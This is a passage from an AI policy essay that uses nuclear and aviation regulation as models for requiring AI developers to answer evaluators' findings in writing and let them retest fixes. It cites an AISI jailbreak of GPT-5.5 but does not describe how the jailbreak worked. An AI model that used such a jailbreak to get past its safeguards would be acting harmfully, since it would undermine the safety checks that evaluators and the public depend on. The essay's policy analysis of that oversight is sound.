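5. If the company does not act, the NRC can fine it, order changes or suspend its licence.

The NRC does not require a formal reply to every minor violation. Companies normally record these violations in their own repair systems, where inspectors can check on them later. This limits paperwork and leaves inspectors more time for serious problems.

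If AI had a similar procedure, someone would have rated the importance of AISI's GPT-5.5 jailbreak, and OpenAI would have explained its repair in writing. AISI would have kept the finding open until it had tested the final configuration. OpenAI could have disputed AISI's assessment, but the dispute would have been on record. Researchers doing a later count like the Belfer Center's would not have had to guess whether a company that said nothing had fixed the problem.

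Companies that are required to respond to findings may not respond honestly. In late 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted several nuclear plants to shut down by the end of the year and check for cracks, but the company running the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio persuaded it to wait until February. Workers then discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The company later paid $28 million and admitted that employees had given the NRC false information. The NRC had inspectors on site and the legal power to close the plant, but it still relied too heavily on what the company told it. This is a strong argument for letting AI evaluators check repairs themselves.

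AI regulators could copy only some of nuclear regulation. Engineers have decades of experience with reactors and broadly agree on what makes one dangerous, while AI evaluators do not yet have an agreed scale for rating findings. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies write such a scale within six months, modelled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels. Examiners would then work inside the companies, as they do at nuclear plants and large banks. Six months looks optimistic, since evaluators struggle to measure even a single ability. A 30-day reply would also be slow for a jailbreak already spreading online, so deadlines would have to depend on the danger.

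The biggest difference is that a reactor's owner needs a licence from the NRC to operate, whereas American and British developers can release a model without one. But governments could require developers to reply to findings without requiring a licence. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, cannot make rules for airlines or aircraft manufacturers. But when it sends a safety recommendation to the Department of Transportation, the department has to answer within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses.

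A similar rule for AI would require a developer to respond to serious findings from recognised evaluators by a deadline and to let the evaluators retest any fix the developer announced. The developer could send sensitive details to the evaluator and a government institute, and publish only a short statement that it had fixed, disputed or declined to fix the problem. A company could still release a dangerous model, but it would first have to give its reasons in writing.
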